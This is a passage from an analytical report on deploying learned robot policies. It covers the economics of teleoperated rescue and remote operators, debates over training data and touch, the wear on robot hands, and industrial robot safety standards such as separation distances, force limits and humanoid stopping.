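Ultra describes its robots as revenue-generating. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that Physical Intelligence, the model's developer, had no revenue in late October 2026. Both can be true, since warehouses pay Ultra to pack their orders, but Physical Intelligence has yet to show what customers will pay for the model itself.

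### How many robots one person can rescue

Suppose a robot handles 165 items an hour, a rate within the range of Ultra's chart, and every failure takes two minutes of a person's time.

| Success rate | Failures per hour | Rescue time per robot-hour | Robots per person, at most | Robots per person, if busy half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3 | 16.5 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 3.3 minutes | 18 | 9 |
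| 99.9% | 0.17 | 0.33 minutes | 181 | 90 |

The maximum is 60 minutes divided by the rescue time. Nobody could reach it in practice, because failures don't wait their turn. If two robots get stuck at the same moment, the second stands idle until the person has finished with the first. When failures come at random from a large fleet, each rescue takes a fixed time $s$, and the person is busy for a fraction $u$ of the hour, queueing theory gives the average wait before a rescue begins:

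$$W = \frac{u\,s}{2(1-u)}.$$

If each rescue takes two minutes, a stuck robot waits an average of one minute when the person who rescues the robots is busy half the time, and nine minutes when that person is busy 90% of the time. These figures overstate the wait in a small fleet, because a robot that is already stuck can't fail again. An employer therefore has to pay the person for some idle time to keep the robots moving.

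Failures with a common cause are worse because every robot in the building may stop at once, for example when a connection drops or a supplier changes its packaging. The last robot waits 16 minutes for help if there are nine robots, and almost three hours if there are 90. More reliable robots can be run with fewer people per robot, which leaves fewer people to help when they all stop.

By the same arithmetic, the number of robots one person could support depends heavily on the meaning of the word Ultra left undefined. If each robot needed help 3.6% of the time, one person could support at most 27. If each robot handled 165 items an hour and needed two minutes of help with 3.6% of them, the limit would be five.

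### What a completed task costs

A robot's cost per task can be written as

$$c = \frac{(P/L + M)/H + w\,h}{v} + e\,K.$$

Here $P$ is the price of the robot, $L$ its lifetime in years, $M$ the yearly maintenance cost and $H$ the hours it works per year. The helper's hourly wage is $w$, and the owner pays for $h$ hours of help per hour of robot work. The robot completes $v$ tasks an hour, including those that a person rescues. The last term covers mistakes that nobody notices in time, where $e$ is their share of all tasks and $K$ is the cost of each.

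A hypothetical packing robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year, for a total of $30,000 a year. It packs 50 items an hour on 300 days a year. A worker who earns $30 an hour packs 150 items an hour. At a success rate of 99%, the robot needs one minute of help an hour, but the owner pays for two minutes because the helper is busy half the time.

| Who packs | Cost per hour | Cost per item |
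|---|---|---|
| Worker | $30.00 | 20 cents |
| Robot, 8 hours a day, shared helper | $13.50 | 27 cents |
| Robot, 20 hours a day, shared helper | $6.00 | 12 cents |
| Robot, 20 hours a day, helper of its own | $35.00 | 70 cents |

The slow robot costs more than the worker if it runs for a single shift, the same at about 11 hours a day, and less at 20. This supports Epoch AI's argument that long hours make up for low speed, but only if there are enough orders to fill the extra hours and the robot can withstand the extra use. If it wears out after two years instead of five, an item costs 22 cents even with 20-hour days.

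Sharing one helper among several robots affects the cost even more than the number of hours worked. A single robot with its own helper costs over three times as much per item as the worker, however rarely it fails. The cost of unnoticed errors can also exceed the savings. If one order in 200 contains the wrong item and each mistake costs $20 to fix, errors add 10 cents per item and almost double the cost of the cheapest option.

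Extra hours don't help on a production line whose stations depend on each other. If the line passes on a part every 60 seconds but a robot needs 90, the whole line slows from 60 parts an hour to 40. The robot can't catch up at night unless somebody has stored parts for it. Two robots side by side would deliver a part every 45 seconds but double the cost of the machines.

Rescues also cost more on a production line. Two minutes of a helper's time costs $1 at the wage above, but if 20 workers must wait, the stoppage costs $20 in wages. A small stock of finished parts between the robot and the next station prevents this, since five parts keep that station busy for five minutes. Packing stations that work independently don't need such a stock, which is one reason they suit a robot that still needs help.

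### 1X and the remote operator at home

A household has only one robot, so the person who helps it has to work remotely. 1X's humanoid Neo is the clearest example of a product that depends on remote assistance. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced that Neo would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day. If Neo doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through the job.

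Neo isn't allowed to pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, even when a person is controlling it, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, has acknowledged that operators will do most of the work at first, The Jerusalem Post reports.

Neo was slow at household chores in early demonstrations. According to DroneXL (2025), it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, two minutes to fold a sweater and five minutes to put a few glasses and dishes in a dishwasher. 1X relied on operators for chores like these, so the slowness came partly from the robot's body and the difficulty of controlling it from a distance. Better software for autonomous work would not by itself have made the demonstrations faster.

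Customers can also rent Neo for $499 a month, for at least six months (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). If an operator costs 1X $20 an hour (an assumed figure), the whole monthly fee pays for about 25 hours of help, less than an hour a day, with nothing left over for the robot. Loading those few dishes would cost $1.67 in wages. Unless 1X charges separately for operators, a subscription at this price can be profitable only if most households need little help. That gives the company a strong reason to make Neo more autonomous.

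Remote help also lets a stranger see into the home. Owners can block any session, define rooms that the robot must not enter, and have people blurred in the operator's view. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that it doesn't sell the data or build profiles from them, and that owners can opt out of contributing data to improve the robot. But Børnich says the product can't get better without customers' data, and he concedes that a security breach is always possible. Someone who took over a robot could move things around the house, which they couldn't do by hacking an ordinary security camera.

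Deliveries have been slow to start. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers booked 10,000 robots, a year's planned production, within five days of the launch in October 2025. The California factory was running by the end of April 2026, but its first robots went to 1X's own staff for testing at home. 1X promised to deliver to some customers in 2026 and to others later. In early November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called the robot "upcoming", and there appears to be no public confirmation that a paying customer has received one.

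### Training data or hidden labour

Supporters of remote assistance see it as the way to make robots autonomous. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, Crowe (2025) calls teleoperation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline". He suggests that 1X should openly sell remote cleaning, with people miles away operating the robot. The customer gets a clean home, the company gets paid before autonomy is ready, and every session adds to the training data.

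The technical argument is sound but limited. Operators take over in exactly the situations that the policy handles badly, and Ross and colleagues showed why a policy needs examples from those situations. Ultra uses its rescues as training examples, and Weave's comparison suggests that a customer's data can halve the number of interventions. Robots in homes should benefit especially, because homes vary more than warehouses do.

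Repeated halving is much less certain to take a robot from a 5% failure rate to 0.1%. That would require about six halvings, and the common problems tend to disappear first. At 99.9% success, the packing robot above fails only about once in six hours, so it supplies very few new examples of failure. A hundred such robots supply more than 16 an hour. This favours companies with large fleets, which they can afford only if the early robots already earn enough to cover the cost of their operators.

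Critics object that paid assistance can hide how little a robot does alone. A customer who comes home to folded laundry can't tell who folded it, and revenue from assisted work looks the same in the accounts as revenue from autonomous work. The blog post *The NEO Robot* accepts that collecting data this way is reasonable, but argues that sellers should tell buyers plainly that someone will be working in their home remotely. 1X did disclose its operators in its launch announcement, but the announcement also said that Neo folds laundry and tidies at the click of a button. Børnich was meanwhile telling journalists that people would do most of the work.

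Other companies disclose less. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers and found that five did not indicate whether the robot was acting by itself. None indicated when a person was steering. The sample is small, and Token Runner couldn't assess 1X's video. A missing label also doesn't prove that anyone was steering.

Both arguments can be true of the same company. Its revenue won't show which matters more, but the number of operator hours it pays for per hour of robot work would, if it published that figure every month for the same kind of job. If operators' help is making the robots more autonomous, the figure should keep falling as the fleet grows. If it stays level, the company is selling remote labour, which may still be a good business but requires more operators as it adds robots.

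## Shortage of training data and limits of robot hardware

Language model developers started with text that people had already written. Robot developers had no comparable stock of movements, so they have to record their own, and each hour of recording takes an hour of a robot's time and usually an operator's as well. AgiBot World, a large teleoperated dataset, contains more than a million recordings from 100 robots. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) reports that these total only 2,976 hours, or about 11 seconds per recording.

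Recordings also suit one kind of robot body best. Hands differ in how many fingers they have, how their joints move together, where their cameras sit and how fast their motors respond, so a company's old recordings may become less useful when it redesigns its hand. Few recordings include touch data, because an operator with a headset usually can't feel the object and many robots can't either. *RoboTacDex* (2026) notes that RoboMIND, for example, has about 15,000 recordings of humanoids but no touch data.

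### A gap of 100,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (August 2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of data, which companies had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

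It is easy to check the first number for text. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens of about three-quarters of a word each, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever sleeping:

$$\frac{15\times 10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 60\times 24\times 365}\approx 86{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

The "one year" is also about right, since π0's 10,000 hours of robot data come to 1.1 years.

It is much less clear that the two numbers are comparable. A reader takes in 250 words a minute, while a two-armed robot that receives 50 commands a second, each with 14 numbers, produces 42,000 numbers a minute plus several streams of video. An hour of robot data therefore contains far more than an hour of text, but most of the numbers barely differ from the ones before, and the five-hundredth recording of the same towel adds very little. Variety may matter more than hours. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an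 earlier study of video pretraining in which adding diversity helped more than adding size. Robots also may not need as much data as a language model, because most VLAs start from a network that has already learned about everyday objects, such as towels, from the web.

Goldberg's assumption about the rate of collection is now the most out of date. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people upload 4.9 years of video a day to the company's app. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years. Figure says it is on a path to a hundred times as much, which would cut the time to seven months. However, the videos are raw uploads of people doing chores and contain no robot commands. The size of the data gap now depends mostly on how much robot data such video can replace.

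### What each kind of data supplies

The sizes in the table come from *PRIME W0* (2026) for teleoperation and simulation, *PDRVLA* (2026) for handheld grippers, *ZEGO* (2026) for video of people, and Goldberg for working robots. These are examples of datasets that developers have used, and larger ones may exist.

| Source | Supplies | Lacks | Example of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The robot's own images and commands | Speed of collection, usually touch | 6,000 hours |
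| Handheld grippers with a camera | Gripper movements in many places, without a robot | Commands for the robot's joints | 10,259 hours |
| Video of people | Huge variety of homes, objects and tasks | Forces and robot commands | 1,000,000 hours |
| Simulation | Unlimited repetition, exact positions | Realistic friction and contact | 1,000 hours |
| Working robots | Real objects and real failures | Variety beyond the job | 22 robot-years |

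Wearable devices such as gloves fall between teleoperation and video. The wearer handles objects directly, so the recording shows how a person grips them. Pei describes a comparison in which 10,000 hours of glove data led to better results than two million hours of web video, after identical further training on the robot. But more human data is not always better. In the DexWild study, a 5:1 mix of human to robot data did worse than a 2:1 mix.

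Goldberg favours data from working robots. Most factory robots repeat the same motion all day, so a network would learn little from their data, and companies save little of it. He proposes combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning, to make robots reliable enough for paid work. The data they record on the job then help them learn related tasks. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines collected 22 years of data in four calendar years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. The company used this data to move from sorting parcels to stacking them. This is a good example of the method, although stacking boxes is still very different from folding shirts.

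### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that video of people is the wrong data for teaching robots dexterity, however much of it companies collect.

Robot companies hope to repeat the successes of speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks notes that these systems learn from enormous datasets, but that engineers first put the data into a suitable form by splitting sound into frequency bands, keeping neighbouring pixels together and dividing text into tokens. They could do so because people already knew how to record speech, pictures and writing for someone else to understand later. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

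Brooks then argued that human dexterity depends on touch. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Tesla and Figure had both announced that they would train humanoids on video of people, which records nothing these receptors sense. For *Project Go-Big*, Figure planned to film in some of the 100,000 homes owned by the investment company Brookfield. Brooks concluded that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

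The match experiment is weaker evidence than it first seems. The woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost that feeling, whereas a robot that never had touch could learn other methods, as one of Brooks's readers objected. The woman also managed to light the match. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she handles objects very differently from other people, and that nobody can pick out an object inside a dark bag without touch. A third reader pointed out that language models write well without ever having seen or felt what the words refer to. Brooks admits that their success surprised him too.

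Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was far more optimistic. In March 2025 he called it "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to robot developers and Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Brooks's forecast is easier to test because it is about a specific event. It may already be wrong, if CATL's humanoids insert connectors as well as the company claims and cost less than workers. CATL has made claims about speed and reliability but not cost, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecast has failed.

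### What robots learned from people in 2026

Results from 2026 weaken Brooks's claim that video of people is the wrong data. Pretraining on Index raised Helix 2.5's success rate in unfamiliar homes from 8% to 56%. The model had no other pretraining, according to Tencent Technology, so the gain did not come from an underlying vision-language model.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested the effect in smaller steps, training five versions of a model with the same robot data and between 0 and 7,831 hours of human video. The success rate on four real tasks rose with each increase in video. Each version had only 80 trials, so any single rise could be luck, but if video made no difference, the five versions would rank in this order only about once in 120 experiments. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) notes that another project, HumanScale, found that an hour of human data can be more useful in pretraining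 than an hour of robot data.

The largest test so far also shows how slowly performance improves with more data. *ZEGO* reports that when the developers of a model called Dyna-2 increased its human video from 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours, its average score on 14 tasks rose from 20% to 53%. That is an average of 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Nobody has shown that the trend would continue, but at this rate a score of 100% would take about 19 billion hours of video. Developers will therefore probably need better data or practice on the robot as well as more video.

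Human video has not replaced robot data either. Physical Intelligence took models with different amounts of robot pretraining and trained them all on the same human data. Models with little or no robot pretraining represented human and robot recordings very differently, and only large, varied robot pretraining made the representations similar. This seems to conflict with Figure's result, but the difference may be due to Figure using human video at the start of training and Physical Intelligence adding it at the end.

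Brooks's premise about touch has held up better. Figure's chores, making beds and tidying toys, mostly require looking and pinching, and Brooks's side already considered such work possible. His essay quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who says that towels can be folded without touch sensors and with a precision of one to three centimetres. *EgoStudy* (2026) found that more human video improved predictions of wrist movement more than predictions of finger movement. Finger control does seem to benefit, since *EgoScale* (2026) reports steady gains on robot hands with many joints, but it may require more than video.

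Robots have also done some harder tasks. Brooks cited Holson's "Robot Olympics" as a list of things that any eight-year-old can do and humanoids can't. Physical Intelligence's robot has since won medals in all five categories, though it failed about half the time and was not a humanoid. More training data would not have helped it with a task involving a shirt, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

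Figure no longer relies on vision alone. Its current robot has fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, and Figure credits these sensors and the cameras in the palms for the robot's ability to pick out single pills and dispense exact amounts from a syringe. This makes Brooks's ten-year forecast look less certain, but it supports his view that touch matters. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030.

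### Hands that wear out

A robot needs a durable hand however good its policy is. According to Pei, a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and the makers of leading robot hands rate them for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. At that pace, a hand would reach its rated limit in one to two months. It might last longer with light objects or fail much sooner with heavy ones. Companies that install robots reported popular hands breaking after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object.

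Wear can cost more than electricity or maintenance staff. The Wuji Hand costs about $16,000, and its maker claims it lasts for more than 300,000 grasps. If it lasts for 300,000, each grasp costs about five cents, a quarter of the worker's cost per item in the earlier packing example. A hand that lasted for a million grasps at the same price would cost 1.6 cents per grasp.

Fragile hands also make it harder for robots to learn from practice. Physical Intelligence's robots practised folding in rounds of 300 to 600 attempts, and a hand that breaks after 50 heavy grasps could not finish one round. Grippers with two parallel fingers are tougher, and Brooks notes that they remain the most common robot hand.

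Designers can put a robot hand's motors in the hand itself or in the forearm, and both placements have drawbacks. Motors inside the fingers and palm give precise control, but 16 to 20 of them leave little room for heat to escape. A motor's force grows with its current, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Holding a load twice as heavy therefore produces about four times as much heat, even if the fingers don't move. Motors in the forearm pull the fingers with tendons. This makes the hand lighter, but tendons stretch and go slack, so someone has to tighten and recalibrate them. Patent analyses suggest that Tesla's Optimus V3 uses this design, with 25 motors in each forearm.

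The forearm was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often at BMW. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile for investors, adds that Figure learned lessons about the electronics in the forearm and wrist, and simplified the cooling in its next robot. The pilot was also a short test of wear, because moving 90,000 parts takes fewer than a third of the 300,000 grasps that leading hands are supposed to survive.

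Payload is hard to compare across robot hands. Only seven of the 21 commercial hands that Pei lists have a published force or payload. The makers of one motor-driven hand rate it for 30 kg, while a cheaper research hand can form all 33 standard grasps but presses with only 2.14 newtons at the fingertip, about the weight of a 220 g object. Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 touch sensors and a human hand has 17,000 receptors, but a robot may not need that many. In one study, researchers reduced the sensors on a hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance.

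Operators have published little about battery life and repair times, although both determine whether a robot can really work 20 hours a day. If a robot runs for $R$ hours per charge, charges for $C$ hours, and breaks down after $F$ days of service for $D$ days at a time, it is available for a fraction

$$a = \frac{R}{R+C}\cdot\frac{F}{F+D}$$

of the time. A hypothetical humanoid that runs for four hours and charges for one can work 19 hours a day. If its hand also fails once a month and the repair takes three days, the average drops to 17.5 hours. Swappable batteries and spare hands would recover most of this time, at the price of more equipment.

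### Fitting a robot into a workplace

A robot that runs its model over the internet also depends on the connection. With π0, the arm needs a new chunk of movement commands every half second and may run out if computation and network delay together take longer. Even a shorter delay can make the robot miss a moving item. A humanoid's balance controller has to run on the robot itself because it can't tolerate any network delay.

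Brooks says some customers of his warehouse-robot company, Robust AI, insist on keeping the robots off outside networks. These customers can't use a cloud model or a remote operator, and the developer gets no data from the robots' mistakes.

Robots of the same design also differ slightly in how their cameras are calibrated and how their joints respond. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* explains that these differences can make a policy work worse on one robot than on another. Calibrating every robot by hand would take too long for a large fleet, so Figure trained a network that uses a robot's camera images to work out where its hands are.

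The robot also has to work with the site's software and machines. A packing robot needs data on which items belong to which order, and it must tell the warehouse software when a parcel is finished. If it drops an item and still reports the order as complete, both the order and the stock records will be wrong. When it gets stuck, the conveyor feeding it has to stop. Engineers must build and test these links at every site, even if the robot can already pack.

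Teaching π0 a new task took from five to more than 100 hours of demonstrations. At $30 an hour, 100 hours of an operator's time would cost $3,000, which is small compared with the price of a $100,000 robot, so engineering and testing are likely to cost more than the demonstrations. If the whole set-up cost $30,000, it would add three cents to each item in a run of a million, but $3 to each item in a run of 10,000. Small companies with short production runs would benefit most from a general-purpose robot, but they have the fewest items over which to spread the cost of teaching it.

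## How robots can injure people and what machine safeguards assume

A robot can injure someone by hitting them, trapping them, dropping something on them or falling on them. It can also injure someone by making a normally correct movement at a dangerous moment.

| Route to injury | Example | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | An arm swings round and hits a worker's head | Distance, or limits on speed and force |
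| Crushing | A gripper traps a hand against a table | Distance, or limits on speed and force |
| Dropped or hot load | A pan of hot oil slips out of the gripper | A gripper that stays closed when the power fails |
| Fall | A humanoid topples onto someone | Distance, or a base that stays upright without power |
| Correct movement in the wrong situation | A robot pours boiling water where the cup usually stands, but someone's hand is there | Training and supervision |

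Sensors can measure distance, speed and force, so engineers have standard ways to prevent most impacts and crushing. The boiling water is harder to guard against. The arm moves slowly, touches nobody and stays inside its permitted area, so an ordinary safety device would not stop it.

### Deaths and injuries on record

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in government records. In 34 of them, the robot was fixed in place, like an arm bolted to the floor. In 32 of the 41, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power.

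Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases. The records describe the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne also describes a death that US investigators examined in 1984, before the study period. A worker had entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting the robot down, and the arm struck them. Investigators later examined a case in which a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed them.

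These jobs resemble the work of stepping in when a learned robot fails. If a helper reaches into the packing robot without switching it off each of the 13 times it fails in a shift, the helper takes the same kind of risk 13 times. A remote operator avoids that risk.

Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counts 77 accidents in the severe injury reports of the US workplace safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, almost all in manufacturing.

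*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, the largest set of US robot-related injury claims. About 85% involved no more than medical care and a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58%, and overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, caused another 21%. In at least 19% of the claims the robot had no power, so many "robot-related" injuries are unrelated to how a robot moves.

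The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate the risk per robot because they had no data on how many robots were in use.

The Ohio and fatality studies do not separate learned policies from scripted motion. Few robots ran learned policies in those years, so the figures mostly describe conventional machines. They show how robots hurt people but not whether a learned policy makes injuries more or less likely.

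### Fences, stops and separation

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots at a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The new Part 2 includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task. For example, an arm that is safe near people when it holds a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife.

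A fence is the simplest safeguard. According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), the standard ISO 13857 sets the fence's dimensions so that nobody can reach the robot over or around it. Where people need to get in often, a light curtain can replace part of the fence. It sends a row of light beams across the opening and stops the robot when something interrupts them. An emergency stop button works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time, so the standards treat it as a supplement to other protection.

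A robot without a fence can use *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that person can reach it. The required distance is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r, \qquad S_h = v_h\,(T_r + T_s).$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person moves at speed $v_h$ during the robot's reaction time $T_r$ and stopping time $T_s$. The robot covers $S_r$ before it starts to brake and $S_s$ while braking. $C$ is how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the sensors don't measure the person's speed, the standard sets $v_h$ at 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

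*Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes an arm that takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.85 m. Suppose the arm moves towards the person at 2 m/s and then slows at a constant rate. It travels 0.20 m before braking and 0.43 m during braking. With an assumed 0.10 m for $C$ and 0.05 m for each position error, the distance is

$$S_p = 0.85 + 0.20 + 0.43 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.68\ \text{m}.$$

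The person's own movement makes up half of this distance, so a shorter stopping time reduces it even if the robot is slow. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of only 0.24 m, before sensor errors, for an arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 0.1 seconds. But the paper assumes that the arm stops within 5 cm from a speed of 5 m/s. At constant deceleration, the arm would need 25 cm, and the separation would rise to 0.44 m.

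### How hard a robot may touch someone

When people and robots work close together, engineers can limit the robot's force and speed so that contact doesn't hurt. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace the limits in ISO/TS 15066 partly to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers applied slowly increasing pressure to 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The limits are therefore closer to pain thresholds than to injury thresholds, and the tests did not include children or frail people. For an impact that lasts less than half a second, the allowed force is at least twice as high as for longer contact.

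Hartmann and colleagues note that these limits are guidance, because they appear in an informative annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. The separation formula is in a binding annex.

To turn a force into an energy, the standard treats the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. According to the values reproduced by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, the chest has a force limit of 140 N and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. Doubling the force for a brief impact gives

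$$E_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} = \frac{280^2}{2 \times 25{,}000} \approx 1.6\ \text{J}.$$

A 1 kg bag of sugar has this much energy after falling 16 cm. The highest allowed speed also depends on the effective masses of the robot, $m_R$, and the body part, $m_H$:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}.$$

The standard estimates $m_R$ as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 10 kg. The chest counts as 40 kg, so the arm may hit it at no more than 0.63 m/s. This is one reason robots designed for contact tend to be slow.

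Speed limits must be much lower where the arm could crush a body part. By the same formula, the arm is allowed to hit a hand that is free to move at up to 1.4 m/s. A hand that lies against a table can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues treat its mass as infinite. Together with the lower force limit for sustained contact, this reduces the permitted speed to 0.16 m/s. They point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but doesn't change its assumed mass, which would allow 0.68 m/s.

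Contact area also matters, because a narrow edge concentrates the force. If pressure is the limiting factor, halving the contact area halves the allowed speed. An integrator can measure the contact area for an arm that always holds the same tool. But a general-purpose robot effectively has a new tool each time it picks something up, and nobody can measure every object in advance.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

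These safeguards protect people only if the sensors, controllers and switches behind them work. ISO 13849 rates each *safety function*, a part of the control system meant to prevent injury, by how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to stop the machine when needed. A broken wire that stops the robot unnecessarily is not a dangerous failure.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Average time between failures at that limit |
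|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The times are for continuous operation. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires performance level d for most robots. Level b is enough for robots whose arms weigh at most 10 kg, press with at most 50 N and move no faster than 0.25 m/s.

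Engineers calculate the rate by adding up the dangerous failure rates of the safety function's parts. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give an example from Siemens, their employer. An emergency stop has a button and its wiring, a safety controller, and two *contactors*, which are heavy switches that cut the power. The dangerous failure rates per billion hours are 0.9 for the button and wiring, 5.0 for the controller and 1.5 for the pair of contactors. The total of about 7.4 is less than a tenth of the maximum level e allows.

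The contactors have a low failure rate because they are redundant. Either one can cut the power alone, and the controller checks both, so it should detect a stuck contactor before the other one fails. The calculation also has to allow for faults that could disable both at once.

Even level d allows some failures in a large fleet. A thousand robots that each work 6,000 hours a year could together have up to six dangerous failures of a safety function per year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because a failure can only injure someone who is in danger before the fault is found. The hourly rates cover only random hardware failures. Software bugs and design mistakes don't occur at a known rate, so the standard sets rules for development and testing that are meant to prevent them.

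### Why the safeguard can ignore the policy

When someone breaks a beam of the light curtain in front of a robot arm controlled by a learned policy, the safety controller opens the contactors, the motors lose power and the brakes hold the arm. The policy may still be computing movements, but the motors can no longer carry them out. If engineers have measured the stopping time at the arm's highest speed and with its heaviest load, the result holds for any movement the policy might command.

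A policy that gets 1.7 items wrong every hour can therefore control a robot whose safety function fails less than once in a million hours. The safety engineer doesn't need to know whether a script, a person or a neural network controls the arm. This approach suits Amazon's Vulcan arm, which works in an area without people.

The approach depends on people normally being outside the robot's reach. In a small kitchen, a robot that needs 1.68 m of separation could hardly move while a person was cooking. The approach also assumes that a simple sensor can detect the danger, which is not true of the boiling water. Software that checks the policy's commands might catch some of these cases, but it has to interpret the scene, which is much harder than detecting a broken light beam.

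The third assumption is that a stopped robot is safe, which is not always true even for a fixed arm. A gripper that opens when it loses power will drop what it is holding, such as a pan of oil, and one that stays closed will keep a caught hand trapped. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to ensure that the arm stays in a safe position during a power failure and to address the risks from gravity and stored energy.

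### A humanoid falls when the power goes off

A standing humanoid has its centre of mass high above two small feet, and its motors constantly adjust its posture to keep it balanced. Without power, the joints of a typical humanoid go slack and the robot collapses. Locking the joints would not keep a robot upright if it was in the middle of a step. A rigid body with its centre of mass 0.9 m up takes about 1.2 seconds to tip from 1° past its balance point to 30°.

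If a 60 kg robot of this height falls flat, gravity releases about

$$E = mgh = 60 \times 9.81 \times 0.9 \approx 530\ \text{J},$$

which is roughly 340 times the 1.6 J allowed for a brief impact to the chest. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. The centre of mass stops a little above the floor, the floor and the robot's frame absorb much of the energy, and the 1.6 J comes from tests of pain rather than injury. But to stay within the limit, no more than 0.3% of the energy could go into the person's chest. If the robot's whole mass were behind the impact, it would exceed the limit after its centre of mass had dropped by only 7 mm.

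A humanoid needs power for as long as it stands, so it has to stop with its motors on. Machine standards distinguish three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 stops the machine and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops it and leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a humanoid's stop to category 1, but category 2 seems a better fit.

They tested such a stop on a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes around a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. A light curtain and a certified safety controller sent the stop command by radio, and the robot's own walking controller then brought it to a balanced standstill in 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. A robot with one foot in the air has to put that foot down before it can stop, and braking too hard can make the robot fall.

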